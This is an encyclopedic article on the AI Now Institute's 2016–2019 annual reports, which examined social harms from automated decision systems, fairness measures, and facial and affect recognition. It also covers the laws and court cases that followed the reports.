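# The AI Now Institute's annual reports on the social harms of AI, 2016–2019

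## The four reports and how their concerns changed

The AI Now Institute is a research center in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, published four annual reports between 2016 and 2019 with a growing group of co-authors. The reports were about the harm that AI systems already in use were doing to workers, benefit claimants, criminal defendants and people under surveillance. Each report included a numbered list of policy recommendations. These were mostly for more research in 2016, but by 2019 they included bans or halts on some uses of facial recognition (software that matches faces in images to identities) and affect recognition (software that purportedly reads emotion, personality or other inner states, usually from the face).

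### From a White House symposium to an institute

The series began with a symposium at New York University (NYU) on 7 July 2016. The Obama White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Economic Council held it with NYU's Information Law Institute. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop and then joined a free public program in the evening. They had received primers beforehand on the symposium's four topics: inequality, labor, healthcare and ethics. The organizers focused on the near term, which NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* describes as the next five to ten years. The first report summarized the day's discussions and added eight recommendations.

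Both co-chairs worked for companies with a large stake in AI. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research Group. They kept those jobs while they built the institute, and the title pages of the 2017 and 2018 reports list both employers. These ties did not visibly soften the criticism in the 2018 report, which uses Google's conduct as the main example in its chapter on corporate ethics.

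The AI Now Institute released its second report on 18 October 2017 (AI Now Institute, 2017), a few weeks before its official launch at NYU in November. The report again grew out of a workshop of 100 invited researchers. The press release, *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, describes the text as reflecting a range of views from the event, but *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) presents the recommendations as the institute's own.

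The four reports draw policy conclusions from academic papers, press investigations and court cases, and contain no experiments. Their factual claims are therefore only as reliable as those sources and the authors' use of them, and some mistakes got in. For example, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists among the events of May 2018 a British voice-recognition system that led to the cancellation of thousands of visas, some of them in error. The Home Office had begun those cancellations in 2014, and a round of press coverage followed in 2018.

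### From research to bans

The reports' demands changed, and their author lists grew from four names in 2017 to ten in 2018 and sixteen in the last report, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019).

| Published | Authors | Main themes | Recommendations | Main addressee | Strongest demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues | Inequality, labor, healthcare, ethics | 8 | Governments, research funders and professional bodies | Assurance that US computer-crime and copyright laws do not bar research into AI accountability |
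| October 2017 | Campolo and colleagues | Labor and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, ethics and governance | 10 | Core public agencies and AI companies | An end to black-box systems in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education |
| December 2018 | Whittaker and colleagues | The accountability gap, surveillance, automated decisions in government, testing on the public | 10 | Government agencies and technology companies | National laws limiting facial and affect recognition, with a right for communities to refuse both |
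| December 2019 | Crawford and colleagues | Unequal power, organized resistance, surveillance, climate | 12 | Lawmakers and regulators | A ban on affect recognition in important decisions about people |

The 2017 demand is milder in its details than in its headline. A black-box system is one whose workings are hidden, by complexity or trade secrecy, from the people it is used to judge and often from the agency using it. Campolo and colleagues wrote that public agencies responsible for high-stakes decisions should stop using such systems, including any pre-trained model, vendor product or in-house program that nobody had reviewed or validated. But they added that the systems should at least be open to public auditing, testing and review, and an agency could meet that minimum and keep its software. Their other recommendations dealt mostly with testing before and after release, records of training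 data and research into workplace monitoring.

The AI Now Report 2018 gave a different diagnosis, an "accountability gap" between those who build and profit from AI and those who bear its failures without redress. Whittaker and colleagues attributed this gap to missing regulation, a concentrated industry, weak governance inside companies, the unequal power of companies and the people they serve, and the cultural distance between engineers and the public. More research would not close such a gap, so they turned to people who could apply pressure, such as the companies' own employees. In March 2018, news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a drone surveillance program of the US Department of Defense, and its employees successfully petitioned the company not to renew the contract. In June, employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce asked their companies to drop contracts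 with the US immigration enforcement agency. The report's recommendations therefore include protection for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors, a right for workers to know what they are building, and seats for rank-and-file employees on company boards.

In the same report, Whittaker and colleagues called for governments to give existing health, education, criminal justice and welfare agencies wider powers over AI in their own fields. They doubted that a single national AI safety body could know each field well enough, and pointed to the US regulators of aviation and road safety as models.

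In 2019 Crawford and colleagues framed the whole report around organized resistance. They described tenants who opposed facial recognition in their buildings and students who protested technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. They presented their 12 recommendations as ways to address uses of AI that widen inequality.

National politics probably contributed to this change. The White House was a partner in the first symposium, but a year later Campolo and colleagues concluded that the Trump administration could not be counted on to support ethical frameworks for AI. Having lost a sympathetic government, the authors had reason to look for allies among workers, courts and community groups, whose concerns the later reports increasingly address. The authors themselves gave the simpler reason that AI systems were spreading faster than any safeguards.

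### Ethics codes: from remedy to problem

The first three reports all discuss ethics codes. In 2016, when few such codes existed for AI, the first report recommended that professional bodies, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), update their codes of ethics to account for the effects of automated systems on social and economic life.

The ACM did issue a new code in 2018, its first revision since 1992. *Documented influence* means that someone can show that a law, company decision or official text draws on a report, not just that it came later and agrees with it. By that standard, the ACM's revision can't be counted as a success for the 2016 recommendation. Campolo and colleagues mention the draft code as one of several efforts under way at the time, alongside those of an engineers' association, an Oxford institute and the Future of Life Institute, but do not trace it to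 their own request.

In 2017, Campolo and colleagues considered all these codes positive steps with a common weakness. The drafters assumed that industry would adopt the codes voluntarily. Nobody tracked whether companies followed them or had found a way to connect a company's adherence to the effects of its systems on the public. Campolo and colleagues therefore recommended that strong oversight and accountability mechanisms accompany any code.

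A year later Whittaker and colleagues titled a section "Why Ethics is Not Enough". They granted that ethics codes give people a shared vocabulary, teach them about risks, and set down promises against which they can later judge a company. Their first objection was that outsiders can't enforce a code. An outsider can compare a company's decision with a published principle after the fact, but can't see how the company made the decision or reverse it. They added that a code may do harm if it leads lawmakers to conclude that binding rules are unnecessary. Their second objection concerned who writes the codes. Drawing on a review of corporate and professional vision statements by the researcher Daniel Greene and colleagues, they argued that such texts leave ethical judgment to a narrow circle of experts and treat the technology as inevitable, so they only cover how to build a system well, not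 whether to build it.

AI Now cited an experiment from North Carolina State University as evidence that codes of ethics fail in practice. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short hypothetical cases on matters such as collecting user data, copying company data to a personal drive and writing software to cheat an emissions test. For each case, participants could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. About half of them, chosen at random, read that their fictional employer built its culture on the ACM code, and saw a brief version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any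 case, among students or professionals.

That result is weaker support than it first appears. The comparison group had also heard an appeal to ethics, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general reminder. The groups were also small. In the case on user data, 8 of the 29 students who had the code chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not have it. Among professionals, 15 of 49 with the code and 22 of 56 without it chose that option. Both differences are in the same direction and neither is statistically significant, but samples of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. McNamara and colleagues also note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, while others found no effect. In NC State's announcement (2018), Murphy-Hill still called maintaining a robust code "an admirable thing" for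 the ACM to do.

Whittaker and colleagues called the study's evidence preliminary in the body of their report, but in the executive summary they wrote that studies show ethical commitments have little measurable effect on software development practices unless companies tie them to accountability. The experiment measured questionnaire answers, not workplace practices, and it did not compare enforced codes with unenforced ones, so it could not have established this claim, though the claim may well be right.

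Google's behavior is better evidence. After the protest over Project Maven, chief executive Sundar Pichai published seven principles for AI and a list of applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and technologies that contravene widely accepted principles of human rights. Journalists then revealed that Google was quietly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Human rights organizations condemned it as a breach of the new principles, and employees organized against it. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project, so the principles at least gave critics a standard to hold the company to. But in February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded applications, including the pledge on weapons. No outside body had the power to stop it, which is the defect Whittaker and colleagues had described in 2018.

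### Climate and the 600,000-pound figure

The list of harms also grew longer. The 2016 themes were social and economic. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues asked for an account of everything that goes into an AI system, including its energy use and the low-paid people who label its data and moderate its content. In 2019 Crawford and colleagues made separate recommendations on climate. They asked governments to make the AI industry disclose its climate impact and wanted impact assessments of AI systems to cover climate too. In support, they reported that creating one language model can emit some 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide.

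The figure of about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum (2019). It is an estimate for a neural architecture search, a procedure in which a computer tries out a very large number of designs to find a good one, in this case for translation. The paper estimates that the search would use about 656,000 kilowatt-hours on a common type of graphics chip, including cooling and other overhead. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that gives 626,155 pounds, or roughly the lifetime emissions of five American cars. The paper's estimate for a single training run of a comparable translation model, without the search, is 192 pounds, so treating 600,000 pounds as the usual emissions for one model overstates them by a factor of more than 3,000.

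The estimate for the search was itself too high. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). The search had tested its candidate designs on a small model, but Strubell and colleagues had assumed a full-sized one. Correcting this reduced the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Accounting for Google's more efficient chips and data centers, and its cleaner electricity, reduced it by a further factor of nearly five. The corrected total was about 3.2 metric tons (7,000 pounds), or 1/88 of the original estimate. Google had an interest in a low number, but it also had records of the search that Strubell and colleagues lacked.

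The concern remains despite the correction. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had emitted 552 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 1.2 million pounds. That is about twice the disputed figure, from one training run within a year of the 2019 report. The error also strengthens the case for disclosure, because careful outsiders were wrong by a factor of 88 about a calculation that the company could check against its own records.

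### After 2019

Whittaker helped organize a worldwide staff walkout at Google in autumn 2018 and left the company in July 2019, some months before the fourth report came out. That report was the last in the numbered yearly series. The institute later published longer surveys of the industry, including *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* and *Artificial Power* (2025), which focus on the economic and political power of the largest AI companies.

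## Bias, secrecy and power in automated decisions

AI Now's criticism of automated decision systems (software that makes, or strongly guides, an official decision about a person, such as bail or hours of home care) starts from a point about data in the 2016 report. Data can mislead because people measured badly, for example by leaving part of the population out of a survey, or because they accurately recorded an unequal world.

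Careful work can remove measurement errors from data, as when a hospital with too few women in its records collects data on more women. But this does not help when the data accurately record inequality. Whittaker and colleagues give the example of a tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants and trained on its own past hiring. The tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon adjusted the software to treat terms such as the colleges' names fairly, but this did not work, and the company dropped the project. To get a different ranking, someone would have had to decide what makes a good applicant without relying on Amazon's past hires.

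### Why fairness measures conflict

The 2018 report describes two kinds of harm from biased data. *Allocative harm* means unfairly withholding a resource, service or opportunity from someone. *Representational harm* means reproducing or strengthening a demeaning stereotype of a group. Crawford argued in a 2017 lecture that stereotypes often come first, shaping the categories and data behind a system that then denies people resources, services or opportunities. Amazon's tool marked applicants down for attending a women's college, which is representational harm. Any woman who lost an interview because of this would also have suffered allocative harm.

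Allocative harm has received more attention from engineers, partly because they can count refusals. They have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness, most of which belong to one of these types:

- Anti-classification: the software ignores race, gender and close substitutes for them, such as ZIP codes.
- Classification parity: the software makes errors at the same rate in every group.
- Calibration: people with the same score turn out the same way equally often, whatever their group.

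Ignoring a characteristic can itself be unfair. In many places women reoffend less often than men, so a bail tool that ignores gender overstates the risk women pose.

Calibration and classification parity conflict for a mathematical reason. Suppose a court scores two groups of 100 defendants each as high or low risk, and 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B reoffend. The scores are equally reliable because, in both groups, 60% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers reoffend. If *h* is the number of high scorers in a group, the number who reoffend is 0.6*h* + 0.1(100 − *h*), so Group A must have 80 high scorers and Group B must have 20.

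| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Non-reoffenders scored high (false alarms) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reoffenders scored low (misses) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Among defendants who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than six times as likely to get a high score as those in Group B. The court could equalize the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but then a high score would no longer mean the same thing in both. These two goals conflict unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. A human judge whose predictions were equally reliable for both groups would produce the same table, so the problem is not specific to software.

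Whittaker and colleagues conclude from such results that no formula can settle what is fair, and they sum up their position as "parity is not justice". The arithmetic supports the first claim. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and that choice is political. But a conflict between two kinds of parity does not show that justice is something other than parity. Whittaker and colleagues defend that claim separately, by arguing that a system is still unfair if police use its accurate, "debiased" crime forecast to harass a neighborhood.

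The bail example also supports this argument. If the court jails high scorers, it jails 32 people in Group A needlessly, whereas if it texts high scorers about their court date, those 32 people get a message they did not need. The table is identical in both cases, so the court can't judge from the numbers alone whether its policy is just. The numbers still matter, because a false alarm rate of 64% is a strong reason not to jail people based on a score. Whittaker and colleagues accept that fairness measures are useful in this way.

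The example also assumes that the court knows who reoffended, but in practice courts mostly know who was arrested again. If the police watch Group A more closely, part of the gap between 50 and 20 is measurement error, and the scores are less reliable than they look.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, to pay for caregivers to visit disabled people at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care to provide. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, joined the program in 2008. She needed help to get out of bed, bathe and go to the bathroom, according to RealClearHealth's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care?* (2018), and her first assessment gave her 56 hours a week. In 2016 an assessor entered Dobbs's answers to a questionnaire into a new computer program,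 which reduced her care to 32 hours. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that nobody explained the cut or gave her a chance to contest it.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services had merged two older programs that January. It reports that federal officials approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to set hours. The tool cut hours for nearly half the people on the program, according to Tech Policy Press.

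The main obstacle in Arkansas seems to have been that officials did not understand the algorithm, although Whittaker and colleagues call it proprietary. *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients, describes an algorithm 16 pages long. Senior officials testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. In a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the underlying system produced different results for the same client. The lawsuits also uncovered a mistake by the company that had set up the software, and The Markup (2020) reported that several people had lost hours of care in error.

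The recipients won in court, but on narrow grounds. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the state had not given one recipient, Ethel Jacobs, proper notice, but he rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards. He had already declined to block the assessment tool for everyone, according to the docket entry in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

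Seven other recipients sued in a state court in January 2017. They said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). They mainly argued that the department had not properly described the new method when it adopted the rule. In May 2018 the judge agreed and barred the state from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule correctly. Legal Aid wanted the nurses to decide again in the meantime, but a federal Medicaid official refused to allow what she called a "subjective methodology", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

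The state then issued a new rule, which took effect in October 2018, and the judge lifted the ban. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed what remained of the case as moot. Whittaker and colleagues overstated the outcome when they wrote that Legal Aid had won a ruling that the program was "erroneous and unconstitutional". The state court had objected to how officials adopted the formula, which they could fix by adopting a formula properly. In 2019 Arkansas was using another algorithmic assessment, and KHOZ, a local radio station, reported on a new lawsuit over cuts made under it. A federal judge later allowed that suit to proceed, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

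### The Houston teachers

In Houston, the obstacle was trade secrecy. From 2011 the school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described the method in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017). The software compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and placed the teacher in one of five bands. From 2012 to 2014 student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts, and aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

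SAS would not show its source code to the teachers or the district, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert witness had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not recalculate an individual score, telling teachers that this would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results. A teacher would therefore have needed the data on all the others to prove a mistake.

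In May 2017 Smith held that Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and let their claim of unfair procedure go forward. He compared them to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test after their urine samples were destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples for themselves. Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. He did not decide how good the scores were, because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.

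The two sides settled in October 2017. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

Whittaker and colleagues used the case to argue that companies selling such software to governments should waive trade secrecy. Smith, however, had written that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper course is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". His remedy was closer to what Campolo and colleagues demanded five months later, that core public agencies stop using black-box systems. A waiver would have helped the teachers in Houston but done less for Dobbs, because Arkansas officials had the formula and could not explain it.

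### Algorithmic management

The reports apply the same concerns to *algorithmic management*, the use of software to hire, schedule, pace, pay or discipline workers. Campolo and colleagues warned in 2017 that it might replace bargaining between workers and employers, and that workers often did not know how employers tracked them or why they had lost a job. Crawford and colleagues gave more examples in 2019. Vice's coverage of their report described Amazon warehouse workers who injured themselves trying to meet production quotas set by software, and others whom the company fired for falling behind.

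Delivery and taxi platforms use software to set pay. In a passage that Inverse quotes, Crawford and colleagues wrote that these companies treat workers as "subjects of constant experimentation". A company can change its formula at any time, and workers find out when they earn less. They also risk "deactivation", which means losing their account and with it their income.

Fairness measures would miss much of this. A quota that is the same for every worker can pass tests of parity between groups and still be high enough to injure people. The complaint is about power, because one side sets the rule, sees all the data and can change the terms alone.

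Food delivery platforms differ considerably, however, in how far they limit workers' freedom over their schedules and activities. Elliott-Negri, Griesbach and colleagues found these differences in *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work*, for which they interviewed 55 workers and surveyed 955. All the platforms they studied used algorithms to assign and evaluate work. Pay has remained hard to understand. Common Dreams (2025) reported a study of seven US platforms, which found that all but Amazon Flex used opaque and changing algorithms to calculate pay.

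### How often, and compared with whom?

All of this evidence consists of collected cases. Dobbs's story proves that such harm occurs, but not how common it is. Cases also reach the public through lawyers and journalists, who look for serious failures. The cases rarely include a comparison with human officials, who can be arbitrary too. In Arkansas, federal officials had favored a formula because they distrusted the nurses' discretion.

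One of Whittaker and colleagues' two replies was that an individual assessor may be biased or mistaken, but a single flawed system can affect a whole population. This is true, and appeals do little to help. As Tech Policy Press points out, a person who wins an appeal gets their hours back, but the algorithm stays the same for everyone else. Scale can also be an advantage, though, because correcting one formula helps everyone it covers, while nobody can correct hundreds of nurses at once. The argument from scale is a reason to think that an error in software does more harm, but not that software makes more errors.

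Their other reply was that the data needed to calculate a rate are missing. Discrimination often becomes visible only as a pattern across many decisions, and agencies neither publish the records nor monitor them. Los Angeles County, for example, adopted a tool in 2013 to predict danger to children and reviewed it only after the death of a child it had failed to flag. Counts of complaints also understate the harm, because few people appeal. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) summarizes work by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva on the software that US insurers use to decide when to stop paying for care. She found that very few patients appeal, although federal watchdogs have concluded that many of the denials are wrong.

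Missing data can't prove that the harm is widespread, though, and the results have been mixed where researchers have had data. Boston adopted an algorithm to assign children to good schools closer to home. An outside evaluation found that it shortened their journeys but reduced racial integration, which the city had hoped to increase. In New Jersey, which largely replaced cash bail with risk scores in 2017, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell, though civil rights groups worried about racial disparities in the scores. Whittaker and colleagues reported both results, neither of which supports a general claim that officials decide better than software, or the reverse. The lack of data does justify demanding that agencies collect and publish it before they rely on a system.

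### The remedies and what became of them

AI Now's main proposal for this was the *algorithmic impact assessment*, a public review of an automated decision system carried out before and during its use. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker set it out in April 2018. An agency would list its systems, assess their likely effects, give outside researchers access, publish the results and invite comments. Affected people could then challenge an inadequate assessment.

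Whittaker and colleagues illustrated the benefits of consulting the people affected with another Boston algorithm, designed to change school starting times. It would have served several worthy goals, including more sleep for teenagers, but it would also have forced many parents to rearrange their working day, and poorer parents were least able to do this. Public anger ended the plan before it began. The city could have learned about the problem with less trouble if it had consulted those parents first.

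New York City offered the first test. Under a 2018 law, the city set up a task force on automated decision systems. AI Now was involved through Whittaker, who was a member, but it is unclear how much it achieved. The city never gave the members a full list of the systems its agencies used. The task force's report, in November 2019, recommended a central office and general principles but no compulsory public assessments, and AI Now published a critical "shadow report" in response. The mayor created a post to oversee algorithms, but his successor abolished it in 2022. A separate law that year requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools annually, which gives the public an inventory but no right to object.

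Canada went further with its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019, which requires federal departments to complete an "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" before they use a system. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels of impact, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a final decision by a human. Departments must publish the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. They must also keep the right to inspect and test proprietary software, which achieves much of what AI Now wanted from a waiver of trade secrecy. But the officials assess their own system, and affected people have no formal power to object before it is used. The shared name and the dates suggest that AI Now influenced the directive, but are not enough to establish it.

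The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, including those that decide on public benefits. They must report the results to a regulator, but the Act does not require them to consult the people affected. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The Act is consistent with AI Now's recommendation, but its text does not cite the reports, and European data protection law had required a similar assessment since 2018.

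No comparable law applies to US agencies and insurers in general. The practices Oliva describes resemble those in Arkansas a decade earlier, and AI Now's 2017 demand to end black-box systems in healthcare and welfare remains largely unmet.

Workers have gained more, at least in Europe. Crawford and colleagues called in 2019 for a right to contest exploitative uses of AI at work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. The directive matches the 2019 recommendation, but again there is no documented influence, and unions and couriers had fought platforms in European courts for years. The directive covers only platform work,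 so it doesn't protect warehouse employees. A 2021 California law requires large warehouse employers to disclose their quotas and forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom.

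## The case against facial and affect recognition

Facial recognition and affect recognition often use the same cameras and come from the same vendors, but the results of affect recognition are harder to check. Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares it with stored faces, and the match is either right or wrong. When affect recognition software labels a person angry, engaged or dishonest, there is rarely an independent record of the feeling to check the label against. AI Now treated affect recognition as a branch of facial recognition but used different evidence to argue against it.

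### From strict rules to a ban

In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues proposed national laws with strong oversight of facial and affect recognition. They wanted communities to have the right to refuse both technologies in public and private settings. They considered public notice insufficient and wanted a high threshold for consent. They also opposed links between private and government databases. They reported other people's calls for an outright ban on facial recognition but did not call for a ban themselves.

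A year later Crawford and colleagues asked regulators to ban affect recognition from important decisions about people's lives. They also asked governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings, such as policing, schools and workplaces, until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. They wanted states to expand on Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before collecting data such as face scans, and lets people sue. They wanted the new laws to cover government agencies as well, which the Illinois law does not.

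### Can software read feelings from a face?

Affect recognition software can work only if a feeling reliably produces a particular expression and other states rarely produce the same one. AI Now based its argument for a ban partly on the lack of research showing such a link. Companies were nevertheless selling the software for decisions about jobs, schooling and insurance, in which someone could lose an opportunity because of a wrong reading. The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, for example, considered a system that would watch students through a webcam and show the teacher a summary of their emotions. Whittaker and colleagues asked how a student could contest such a reading.

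Much of this software draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that a small set of basic emotions have fixed, universal expressions. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examined the evidence for six of them: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to APS's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. They set four conditions for inferring an emotion from a face:

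- Reliability: people who feel the emotion usually make the expression.
- Specificity: people who do not feel it seldom make that expression.
- Generalizability: both of these hold across situations and cultures.
- Validity: researchers have a sound way to tell that the emotion was present.

The evidence for reliability was weak. Barrett and colleagues cite other researchers' pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Studies outside the laboratory gave similar results. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight showed the eye-crinkling smile that psychologists associate with genuine happiness, and all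 eight did so while interacting with other people.

Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion associated with it. An employer would need that number. Suppose an employee is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those 100, close to the figure Barrett gives for anger. If she scowls in 5% of the other 900 moments, perhaps because she is concentrating, software that detects every scowl will report anger 70 times and be wrong 45 times. If she scowls in only 1% of them, it will report anger 34 times and be wrong 9 times. In both cases it will miss 75 of the 100 angry moments.

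Barrett and colleagues found that, for most of the emotions, people made the expected face more often than chance would predict. Whittaker and colleagues had called the basis of affect recognition "debunked pseudoscience" in 2018, before the review came out, a stronger claim than its findings support. A weak link between faces and emotions might still be useful to an advertiser who averages the reactions of thousands of viewers. But it is a poor basis for judging one job applicant, the kind of decision Crawford and colleagues wanted to protect from affect recognition.

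### Masked feelings, voices and context

Researchers in Ekman's tradition attribute much of the variation to people suppressing or exaggerating their expressions to follow social rules. If so, the link between feeling and face could be real even though it is often hidden. This may defend the theory, but it does not help an employer, because applicants have good reason to control their faces in a job interview.

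Research has also produced evidence against the claim of universality. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception. Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist, had earlier co-written a reply to Barrett that defended the research on how people in different cultures interpret expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analyzes photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

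Keltner and three colleagues, including Alan Cowen, offered a different reply alongside the 2019 review. According to APS's summary, they accepted that expressions need not match six emotions one to one, and proposed also measuring voice, head and body movements. A later study from this group, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), used 45,231 videos of people reacting to emotional clips, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish what people reported feeling, a richer account than Ekman's six categories, but they also found very large differences between individuals. Cowen has a commercial interest in the question because he founded Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-reading software.

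Barrett's own theory allows for such systems. According to Northeastern University's *Context reconsidered*, she argues that the psychological meaning of any single signal depends entirely on its relation to others. Software that also takes in voice, words and setting might therefore succeed where face-reading fails. In *EmoBench-M* (2025), He Hu and colleagues tested AI models that process video, sound and text together, and found them well behind humans at recognizing emotions. Models have improved greatly since then, so that gap may have closed.

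Higher scores on such tests would not prove that a system can recognize what people feel, because the tests mostly measure whether its output matches the labels people assigned or the emotion an actor was trying to play. Barrett and colleagues warned that researchers often mistake such agreement for accuracy. A model that matched the labelers perfectly would also repeat all their mistakes about what the person felt.

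### HireVue, Microsoft and the EU ban

Crawford and colleagues used HireVue, a company that assessed job applicants from video interviews, as an example of the problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had already complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. A HireVue spokeswoman said the product helped to remove "very significant human bias" from hiring, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analyzing faces, saying that visual analysis added little to its predictions for most jobs. It continued to assess what applicants said. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw the emotion-reading tools in its Face service, citing the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are.

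The European Union came closest to the ban Crawford and colleagues wanted. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so an employer may still use software that infers emotion from written messages. A call center may also track its customers' emotions, though not its employees'. The ban does not cover insurance or policing, which Whittaker and colleagues had also listed as areas of concern. The Act classifies most emotion recognition in those areas as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

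The wording of the Act suggests that Barrett's review influenced it. The preamble lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the main shortcomings of emotion recognition. Barrett and colleagues had named the same three shortcomings, in the same order and in nearly the same words. The Act cites neither the review nor AI Now, though AI Now may have helped bring the review to lawmakers' attention.

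### The error argument and the Rekognition test

One argument against facial recognition is that it makes mistakes, and more of them about some groups than others. Whittaker and colleagues supported this argument with the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The ACLU compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software matched 28 members to someone else's arrest photo. Whittaker and colleagues gave an error rate of nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white members.

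Those figures are wrong. The ACLU's own account, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018), reports that people of color made up nearly 40% of the false matches and 20% of Congress. That is about 11 of the 28 false matches and 107 of the 535 members.

| | Members of color | White members | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in Congress | 107 | 428 | 535 |
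| False matches | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Share of all false matches | 39% | 61% | 100% |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% | 5% |

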